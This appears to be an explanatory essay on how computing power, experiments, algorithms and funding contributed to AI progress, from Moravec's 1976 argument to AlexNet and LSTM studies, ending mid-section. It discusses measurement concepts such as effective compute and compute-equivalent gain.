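# Experiments, funding and computing power as sources of progress in AI

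## The inputs to AI progress and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and engineering of building computer systems that do things usually thought to require intelligence. These systems have improved a great deal since about 2012, and researchers disagree about why. Some give most of the credit to faster and more plentiful computers, some to better methods or data, and some to increases in funding and the number of people working on AI. The answer matters for forecasting because these inputs may not keep growing together. For example, chips could run short while methods keep improving, or the reverse. The answer is also hard to find because growth in one input contributes to growth in the others.

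### What goes into a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose a design and collect data, and a training procedure then runs through the data, adjusting the weights little by little until the network's outputs come close to what the developers want. In the first stage, called pre-training, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons, for instance by rewarding answers that human graders prefer.

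*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI progress, the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, together with the people whose expertise combines them. Algorithms here include everything from the layout of the network to the details of the training procedure. Compute is the amount of calculation used for some purpose, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

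Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its total FLOP by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. Their chip, the H800, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At a quarter of that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, which comes to $2.2 million at $2 an hour. With the ranges that Denain and Wu allow for pre-training (15 to 35% of peak speed, $1.50 to $3 an hour), the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

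That sum covers only training compute, meaning the compute used in the final run that produces a released model. Before that run, a company uses experimental compute to try out ideas at various sizes and to train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million. The remainder is not all experiments in the strict sense, since it includes generating artificial training data. The figures are also shares of spending, not of FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, training compute is a poor guide to how much compute a company's research uses. It can even fall from one release to the next. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5,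 according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field.

Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference compute used to serve outside users from inference compute that a company uses within a more complex training programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training and to extra compute when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more compute and data in initial training.

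Money buys all of these inputs, so counting it alongside them would be double counting. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, treat spending as another way to look at progress, useful because senior decision-makers control it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget of the year before. But tripling a budget may not triple the research, because rising wages reduce how much a given sum buys and falling chip prices increase it.

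### Three claims about computing power

People who call AI progress "mainly computational" may have any of these in mind:

- More compute makes a given method perform better.
- More compute buys more experiments, and so more ideas.
- More money and staff produce more ideas.

A fixed method performs better when it is trained with more compute. For language models, the improvement is so regular that researchers can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. If progress comes from compute in this sense, an old method on today's machines should get most of the way to today's results without any new discoveries. Researchers can test this directly, at least at modest scale, by training the same design at several sizes.

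Experiments determine which methods researchers have in the first place. A proposed change to a neural network may help or hurt, and researchers have to try it to find out. Compute limits how many changes a team can try, and at what size. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. Someone who thinks progress is computational in this sense believes that researchers limited to the chips of 2012 would not have found today's methods, or would not have recognised them as good. That is compatible with thinking that the methods of 2012 would do badly on today's chips. The spending shares that Denain and Wu found fit this view loosely. They show that companies expect experiments to be worth the money, but not how many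 good ideas another billion dollars of experiments would produce.

Money and staff could drive progress even if chips mattered little to discovery. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. If most ideas arise that way, compute and ideas might rise together because budgets grow, even if neither causes the other. Progress would then be "mainly computational" only in the sense that much of the money went on chips. Hernandez and Brown think it likely that rising investment helped to keep algorithms improving. They draw on a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because that study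 concerns semiconductors, it is at best suggestive about AI.

### Training efficiency and compute-equivalent gain

Dividing credit for AI progress between compute and ideas requires a way to measure the contribution of ideas. Raw test scores are a bad measure because equal gains are not equally impressive. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although each is a gain of five points. They instead hold the result fixed and count the FLOP needed to reach it, just as computer scientists judge a sorting method by how much work it takes to sort a list of a given length.

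Training efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If half the compute now suffices, training efficiency has doubled. Many authors call its growth "algorithmic progress". Ho prefers "software progress", because better data also lowers the compute required, and an overall measurement does not separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers usually estimate growth in training efficiency by taking the improvement in AI systems, subtracting the part that growth in training compute explains, and counting the rest as efficiency, whatever its source.

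Counting in FLOP excludes the price of computing. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP required to reach a given standard of image recognition fell tenfold over four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching the same standard by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. That fall in cost also reflects cheaper chips and cloud services and better use of the hardware.

For a single innovation, the corresponding quantity is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to match an older one. To calculate it, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure the performance of two models trained with the same compute, C, one with the improvement and one without. They then estimate how much compute, C′, the old method would have needed to match the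 better performance. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times the compute, the gain is 5.

One case that Davidson and colleagues examine is Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. But a calculator does not help with most tasks other than arithmetic, while 20 times the training compute would help with nearly every task. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore specific to the test used to measure it.

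Compute-equivalent gain can be shown on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step to the right means ten times more, and performance on the vertical axis. Each method traces a rising line. A better method's line is further to the left because it reaches each level of performance with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal gap between the lines. The vertical gap shows how much better the better method performs at the same compute.

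Ho uses this picture to explain software progress but warns that it is too simple because it assumes the lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute increases, and the improvement is scale-dependent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single number such as "5×" is the value of f(C) at one chosen scale.

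### Effective compute and the division of credit

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a reference date. It estimates how much compute the methods of that date would have needed to match a given model. Hernandez and Brown let those methods use more compute, with a correspondingly larger network and more data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

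Ho notes a weakness in the concept. Developers can train a small model with little compute on the outputs of a bigger one (distillation), and the small model then looks extremely efficient. The bigger model's training compute usually isn't counted, and distillation alone doesn't let anyone surpass the bigger model.

If training compute grows 4× and training efficiency grows 3× in one year, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12×. Counting in doublings shows how much each contributed. Growth of 4× is 2 doublings and growth of 3× is about 1.58, for a total of about 3.58. Compute therefore contributed 2 of the 3.58 doublings, or about 56%, and efficiency contributed the other 44%. Dividing the logarithm of each factor by the logarithm of 12 gives the same shares.

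The logarithmic scale is there for a reason. On an ordinary scale the answer depends on which factor one counts first. Compute first takes the total from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, and efficiency then adds 8. Efficiency first adds 2, and compute then adds 9. Doublings come out the same in either order. (Shapley values, a rule from game theory, deal with the problem by averaging over the orders.)

The growth rates in the example are close to published ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute budgets for notable models grew 4.1× a year. Ho and co-authors found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute required for a given performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under 3× a year. Ho's best guess in 2026, after including post-training, was around 10× a year, which would lower compute's share from 56% to 38%.

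A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes the two factors multiply and do not influence each other. Much of the debate is about whether this assumption is correct.

The usual formula, in which capability equals efficiency times training compute, assumes that a 3× efficiency gain is worth 3× at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an extreme alternative in which efficiency counts only up to the level of training compute. If both inputs equal 10, capability is 100 under either formula. Tripling efficiency alone raises capability to 300 under the usual formula but leaves it at 100 under the alternative, because there is not enough compute to use the better methods. Tripling both inputs gives 900 under either formula. Under the alternative, tripling compute alone would give only 300, so the value of better methods depends on how much compute is available, and no fixed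 percentage properly describes their share of the progress.

The gains from separate innovations do not reliably multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to measure its contribution. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7×, but the components together produced a gain of 7.9×.

Compute also influences progress indirectly, by making possible the experiments that lead to better methods. Suppose that half of the efficiency gain in the example (half of its 1.58 doublings) would not have happened without a growing supply of experimental compute. Computing power would then account for 78% of the progress, counting this indirect influence. This figure rests on the same data on compute and performance, but a different account of where the ideas came from. Better models, in turn, bring in revenue and investment,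 which buy more chips.

### Elasticity, substitutes and complements

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a café stays open 1% longer and sells 0.5% more coffee, the elasticity of sales with respect to opening hours is 0.5. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5, the café would have to quadruple its hours to double its sales. It usually falls as hours lengthen, because few people want coffee in the middle of the night.

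How fast an elasticity falls depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Inputs that can replace each other are substitutes, while inputs that are of little use without each other are complements. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere in between. If researchers and experimental compute are close substitutes, a company short of chips can compensate by hiring more people to design each experiment more carefully. If they are strong complements, the new hires have to wait for chips, and compute is a bottleneck.

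Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research into one quantity, research effort. Its growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. For example, if a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff and 70% on experimental compute, and staff grows by 20% a year while compute grows by 60%, its research effort grows by 6 + 42 = 48% a year. The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so if training efficiency also grows by 48% a year, the return is 1. The weighting relies on companies dividing their budgets well, because spending shares reflect what companies believe about the value of people and chips, and those beliefs may be wrong.

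## From the 1950s to 2012: computer speed, research money and better algorithms

Researchers were debating whether AI needed faster computers or better ideas long before today's language models. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI programs followed rules that people had written by hand. Researchers had no scaling law to settle the question, so they argued from the size of brains, what their budgets had bought, and the few problems, such as chess, on which they could measure progress.

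### Moravec's case for faster machines

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a robotics student at Stanford, argued that AI had disappointed because its computers were about a million times too weak. He based this figure partly on vision. He estimated from the anatomy of the eye and the visual cortex that a person applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds for one such operation, so the gap was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. He divided this by ten because a program need not apply every operation everywhere, but a separate estimate for the whole brain raised it back to about a million.

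He thought that researchers with so little computing power waste their time looking for efficient methods that may not exist. He compared them to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. It is easier, he argued, to learn about lift from a bad aeroplane that flies, and a strong enough engine will get one off the ground ("With enough power anything will fly"). More computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and the results would often suggest improvements. He expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy the power they lacked.

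It took longer. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the requirement at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), roughly a hundred times his earlier figure, and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. He also had an explanation for the slow progress since the 1950s. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by his account the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for all thirty years. AI laboratories had bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones:

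| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, and the power of their machines doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive vans across the country.

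AI had far more computers in 1990 than in 1960, so researchers could run far more small experiments. If this history is right, though, they could not run bigger ones. The slow progress in those years suggests that the size of experiments mattered more than their number, or that experiments on 1-MIPS machines were too small to teach researchers much about vision or speech.

Chess was Moravec's main exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily from beginner's level in 1956 until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec credited a few good ideas, found by trial and error, but mainly a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Richard Sutton also used chess as an example in his 2019 essay on the same theme. But chess has exact rules and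 a clear winner, which makes it unusually easy to turn computing power into better play.

### The view that ideas were missing

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned note filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory. The note expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. It takes the view that existing machines could achieve it if programmed well enough, but allows that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power.

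He also made the good practical objection that a slow computer can do whatever a fast one does, given enough time and memory. By Moravec's own estimates, a full analysis of a 1000 × 1000 picture should have taken about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force method for vision existed, Moravec could have demonstrated it.

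This seems right as a reply to the claim that good methods existed and only lacked a fast machine, but it is weaker against the claim about experiments. At 160,000 seconds per picture, a researcher with sole use of a computer could process about 200 pictures a year, which is very few for developing a method by trial and error. In his later essay *ripples and puddles* (2000), Moravec conceded that the missing-ideas view can seem plausible for reasoning, but called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears process megabytes of raw data per second, which alone would have overwhelmed the computers of the time.

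The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed up AI. Hanson also pointed out that many researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because they expected computing power to be the limit there. They worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, and a close match between computer speed and progress in chess is weak evidence about those problems.

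Moravec used a small model to estimate the pace of progress. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year, that each has a computer that costs the same, and that human-level AI needs a million times the power of one of those computers. If the price of computing halves every year, they reach it in year 20, since twenty doublings make about a million. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have enough power by year 14. But Moravec thought that discovery depends on luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he did not believe that ten people could do the necessary trial and error.

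Hanson replied that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers produce with given machines. Such a function would show whether researchers and experimental compute are substitutes or complements, but neither man had data on this. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but he maintained that computing power ordinarily determined the rate of progress.

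### What research money bought

Moravec thought that AI researchers did without supercomputers mainly because they lacked money. In the United States, much of the money for AI research came from the military. According to Defense Media Network, the defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) became involved in AI in 1963, when J.C.R. Licklider was a programme manager there. That year ARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2.2 million for Project MAC, which included an AI group. By Moravec's account, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 had made the government willing to support AI in case it suddenly worked. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) also lists Sputnik, along with the wars in Korea and Vietnam, among the crises behind federal support for computing.

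Project MAC extended the institute's earlier work on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Time-sharing spread far beyond AI, but its effect on AI is harder to judge. The effect of funding is clearer in machine translation from Russian, which the government had backed since the 1950s. By 1966 US agencies had spent about $20 million on it, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found the results slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Funding then largely stopped. Moravec later said that the shortage of computing power had been too large for even that much money to overcome. An equally plausible explanation is that nobody knew how to represent meaning in a computer.

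American military support for AI fell around 1970, as the Vietnam War wound down and Congress demanded that defence research have a direct military purpose. Laboratories kept using their ageing PDP-10s. Stanford's one significant upgrade in the 1970s, to a 1.5-MIPS machine, was a gift from the manufacturer.

In Britain, funding cuts followed poor results. The Science Research Council published a review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 and afterwards supported the subject at only a few universities. Lighthill's main technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, looking six steps ahead means examining a million sequences, and a machine ten times faster can look only one step further. By that reasoning, Moravec's million-fold increase would add only six steps. The complaint is serious where a few extra steps help little, but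 in chess they turned out to help a lot.

Funding returned in the 1980s. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 and spent about $400 million, mostly on parallel computers designed for logical deduction. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which put £350 million of public and industrial money into information technology, including AI. The Japanese project is a problem for the view that speed is what matters. Wlodzislaw Duch, a neural-network researcher who took part in the 1998 exchange with Hanson, recalled that its leaders had emphasised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform, and that "not much came out of it". The project showed that speeding up one kind of operation helps little if that operation is not the bottleneck. It is unknown whether the same money would have achieved more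 if spent on ordinary fast computers.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel machines and military applications of AI, including a self-driving land vehicle. It supported the Connection Machine, a computer built from thousands of small processors, and several AI laboratories received one. Moravec spent part of 1992 trying to run his robot-mapping program on a version with 4,096 processors. After about half a dozen attempts he got the equivalent of 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He said that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use, and that by the time engineers had made special hardware usable, the same power was available more cheaply in general-purpose computers.

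Road-following vehicles did improve, notably Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, which the initiative helped to fund. Moravec noted that robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country by 1998, and he attributed the change to processing power. But the project had also trained people and paid for years of work on the software, which a comparison of processor speeds leaves out. Because the billion dollars paid for both computing power and research, their effects are hard to separate.

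### Grace's study of six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked for direct measurements of how much algorithms had improved in Boolean satisfiability, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (chiefly mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. She collected contest results, rating lists and published records. Where programs from different years had run on the same hardware, she could measure the gain from algorithms directly. Elsewhere she subtracted an estimate of the gain from faster hardware from the total improvement.

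She found that, overall, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If progress is counted in doublings, algorithms contributed between a third and a half of the total. The estimate is rough, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence".

Boolean satisfiability has some of the best data on progress in algorithms. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, and regular contests publish each program's running times. Grace compared 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that had appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. Over two years, the best solution time fell by 35% on average (about 19% a year), which is a speed-up of 1.54×. If processors had doubled in speed over the same two years, algorithms would have improved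 about 60% as much as hardware, measured in doublings.

The rate of improvement varied widely around the average. Performance on problems that had taken under a second improved by 9% a year, and on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds by 24%. Examples that experts pick to illustrate progress show much faster improvement. The time needed to solve one problem fell from over 3,000 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, although it is unclear what hardware was used. Grace therefore trusted contests more than retrospective accounts. She also warned that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about.

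Chess, Moravec's favourite example, shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of hardware from that of software. Programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means scoring about 64% against the weaker player.) Earlier experiments suggested that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one level deeper, and that each level was worth about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. If speed doubles every two years, hardware then accounts for about 39 of the 50 points. Above 2,000, each extra level adds fewer points, so the hardware share falls. Better software clearly mattered too. With the same number of processors, the leading program of 2006 was rated 256 points below the top program of 2013. Grace concluded only that the data were consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress.

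In other domains, the split between hardware and algorithms was more lopsided or impossible to estimate. Mixed-integer programming looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, as in scheduling aircraft. Its software, tested on modern hardware, roughly doubled in speed every year, but the field had drawn attention because it was improving so fast. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, while the computing time behind the records rose about 10,000-fold, and Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from hardware. In machine learning, she found shrinking gains in percentage accuracy, with recent acceleration in some vision tasks. She found no estimate of hardware's share there, so the domain closest to modern AI contributed least to the overall figure.

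### Progress across algorithm families

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid a biased selection by including every problem treated as important in 57 textbooks. This gave 113 "families" of algorithms, whose improvements since the 1940s they traced using more than 1,137 research papers. They measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case, rather than timing programs.

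One family of algorithms solves the maximum subarray problem: finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. The obvious method tries every start and end point and adds up the numbers between them, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. The best method goes through the list once, in about n steps. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) puts the improvement at a trillion-fold for a list of a million numbers, compared with about 30,000-fold from hardware over thirty years. For a list of ten numbers, the improvement from the algorithm would be only a hundredfold.

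The comparison with hardware therefore depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware for problems of size one thousand, 30% for size one million and 43% for size one billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those sizes. About half of the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone found a method whose number of steps no longer grew exponentially with the size of the problem. For those problems, better algorithms avoided the combinatorial explosion that had worried Lighthill, which no realistic increase in computer speed could have done.

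These gains came in large, rare steps, whereas Grace saw fairly smooth curves. Both findings can be true because contest programs improve through many small adjustments that don't change the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson did not count such adjustments. They also left out approximate methods, which do not guarantee the best answer. Neural networks have no such guarantee either, so the study is little evidence of how fast methods for training them improved.

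Counting steps can also make an algorithm look good when it is useless in practice. Some methods for multiplying matrices are faster in theory but have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed more exact step counts for 65% of the families and found no general tendency for fixed overhead to rise, so the problem probably does not affect the main result.

### Why would hardware and algorithms improve together?

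In 2013, drawing partly on a draft of Grace's report, Hanson asked on his blog Overcoming Bias why algorithms seemed to improve at nearly the same rate as hardware. Large companies develop chips through coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms, mostly for their own special problems, so it would be odd if the two improved at the same rate by coincidence.

He considered four explanations. Both technologies are digital, which may make them easier to reason about formally, but plenty of other digital technologies improve more slowly. Both chip designers and programmers use software, so better software might speed up both, though this does not feature prominently in accounts of either field. Better algorithms might lead to better hardware, but that was not what he had heard from the industry. He found it most plausible that better hardware leads to better algorithms. Researchers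 always have decent ideas that need more computing power than they have, and faster machines let them try more of those ideas, some of which work.

Hanson soon added another way in which hardware could be responsible. People may already know a better algorithm that is slower on the problems small machines can handle. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n. At n = 500 the old method is twice as fast, and at n = 10,000 the new one is ten times as fast. Programmers will switch when their machines can handle problems larger than 1,000, and it will look as though algorithms improved that year, although the new method was already known. Sherry and Thompson found that the advantage of better algorithms usually grows with the size of the problem, which makes this explanation plausible.

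Their results also cast doubt on the idea that algorithms and hardware generally improve at similar rates. Hanson thought that algorithm gains were "well within a factor of two" of hardware gains, but his examples came from fields known for progress. In one example, computers solved a production-planning problem 43 million times faster after 15 years, with a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Grace thought that an expert had very likely chosen that case for its large speed-up. Textbook algorithms have no common rate of improvement. The apparent match with hardware may arise partly because people measure and report the fields in which algorithms kept up.

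The timing of discoveries also counts against the idea that faster trials drive progress in algorithms, at least for textbook algorithms. Sherry and Thompson found that computer scientists started 23 new families in the 1970s and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both rates fell in later decades, while processors were still getting faster rapidly. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical best, or the easy discoveries may already have been made. Either way, more computing power was not enough to sustain the rate of discovery. That makes sense for algorithms that people can design and prove correct on paper. Chess programs and satisfiability solvers depend more on rules of thumb, which programmers have to test, so faster trials should matter more there.

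Hanson proposed a test of whether better hardware leads to better algorithms. Single processors had stopped improving so quickly, while machines that do many things in parallel had not. If hardware drives progress in algorithms, then algorithms for parallel machines should keep improving and algorithms for single processors should improve more slowly. But researchers would also move to parallel algorithms because parallel machines are the useful ones, so the same pattern would appear even if being able to run more trials had no effect on discovery.

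Running old and new programs on both old and new computers would partly show whether better algorithms depended on faster hardware. If the new program is slower than the old one on the old computer but faster on the new one, it needed the better hardware to be useful. If it is faster on both, the timings don't show whether its inventor worked it out on paper or found it after many failed trials on a fast computer. Rising budgets could also have produced better chips and better algorithms separately. Distinguishing these explanations would require records of what researchers tried, how much computing each attempt used and how they came to the idea. None of these studies has such records.

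Grace includes one first-hand account, a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. It discusses the team that won the main image-recognition contest in October 2012 with an error rate of 15%, when everyone else had about 25%. LeCun wrote that the team had used a fairly old method but had programmed it so efficiently on graphics processors that training took about a week on a single machine. They then spent eight months trying "various tricks" to improve the results. By his account, faster hardware made an old idea work well and also made it practical to look for new ones.

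## From 2012 to 2018: how cheap experiments teach researchers what works

The team LeCun described was Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto. Before their network, AlexNet, won the contest in 2012, only a minority of computer vision researchers believed that a program could learn what to look for in an image directly from data, but afterwards most did. AlexNet is also a good first example of how fast computers may help people discover good methods as well as run them.

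### AlexNet and graphics processors

AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples. It had 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), video-game chips that cost about $500 each. At top speed, the two could have performed about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in six days. A modern training run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 600,000 times as much computation.

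A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks because training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues ran a network of the same general type as AlexNet about 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. If AlexNet gained as much, the Toronto team had time for about 40 full training runs, one after another, in the eight months they spent trying tricks, while a single run on an ordinary processor would have taken most of a year.

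AlexNet had essentially the same layout as a much smaller network that LeCun trained in 1989, and for the next twenty years such networks did no better than rival methods. GPUs let the AlexNet team try many variations and train a much bigger network, which needed two cards because it did not fit in the memory of one. The case does not show which of these mattered more. The team expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, which is a claim about size rather than experiments. AlexNet also benefited from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had begun to build in 2007 and that was far larger than earlier ones.

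### The argument for cheap experiments

A computer scientist can often prove on paper that a sorting method works and how many steps it needs, but researchers can seldom predict from theory whether an extra layer, or a different way of adjusting the weights, will make a neural network train better. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI research, attributes to an imagined sceptic the premise that "you need to actually run the experiments to know what works."

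If that is right, the time a trial takes limits how fast anyone can learn. A researcher with one machine gets about 17 answers a year from three-week trials and more than 300 from overnight trials. Researchers can also learn more from a result that arrives the next morning, because they still remember why the change seemed promising and what else was different about that run. After three weeks, they have forgotten much of this. A run that fails because of a programming mistake wastes one night instead of three weeks. Through many quick results, researchers develop a feel for which changes tend to help, even when they can't explain why. This makes their next guess more likely to be right, so faster machines increase both the number of trials and the quality of the ideas tested.

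If each idea has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of ideas that succeed | 5 trials | 50 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 4% | 18% | 87% |

A researcher with slow machines and little intuition will probably find nothing. Running ten times as many trials makes a success more likely than not, and if better intuition also doubles the success rate, a success becomes very likely. The 87% figure is a little too high, because it assumes that the researcher has the better intuition from the first trial. If the success rate instead climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over the 50 trials, the chance of at least one success is about 78%.

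Even that requires running the trials one after another. A researcher who starts all 50 at once can't use the results of one to improve the next, so the chance stays at 64%. This mattered because it was easier to use extra chips to run more experiments at once than to make one experiment finish sooner. Google researchers reported in 2018 that for any given network there seemed to be a limit to how much extra chips could shorten training.

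In June 2017 Sutskever, who had by then co-founded OpenAI, wrote in an email that OpenAI later published that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments was much less useful. He thought university laboratories had been able to compete with Google because a large cluster of machines had allowed Google to run more experiments, but not bigger ones. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could manage in about the same time. He thought this had made the smallest cluster needed to compete 10 to 100 times larger.

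The 95% is one person's impression. But Sutskever had helped to build AlexNet, and his view is a problem for any version of the argument that only counts trials. Researchers may learn less from fifty trials of networks that are too small than from five of networks that are big enough, much as Moravec's account of 1-MIPS machines suggested. Small trials can mislead researchers about large models, though not always. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common.

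The calculation leaves out the researcher's own time. Suppose that programming an idea takes two days and training takes six. If a new machine trains 48 times faster, training takes three hours and the whole cycle falls from eight days to just over two, so the researcher can try less than four times as many ideas. The calculation also assumes that researchers never run out of equally promising ideas, but people usually try their best ones first. And it gives every success the same weight, whether it is a tiny improvement or AlexNet.

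A more serious omission is that trials can give the wrong answer. Suppose that 2% of ideas are good and always succeed in trials, but that 5% of the useless ones also succeed by luck. Fifty ideas will produce, on average, one real success and about two and a half false ones. Most of the apparent discoveries are then mistakes, and learning from them quickly gives a researcher the wrong intuitions sooner.

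### Testing designs for LSTM networks

Two large studies from this period show how much experimentation it takes to learn reliably what works. Both concern the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in the 1990s. An LSTM reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a recording of speech, one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Components called gates learn when to store something in that memory, erase it or use it. LSTMs had become a standard choice for language and speech, and researchers kept proposing variants.

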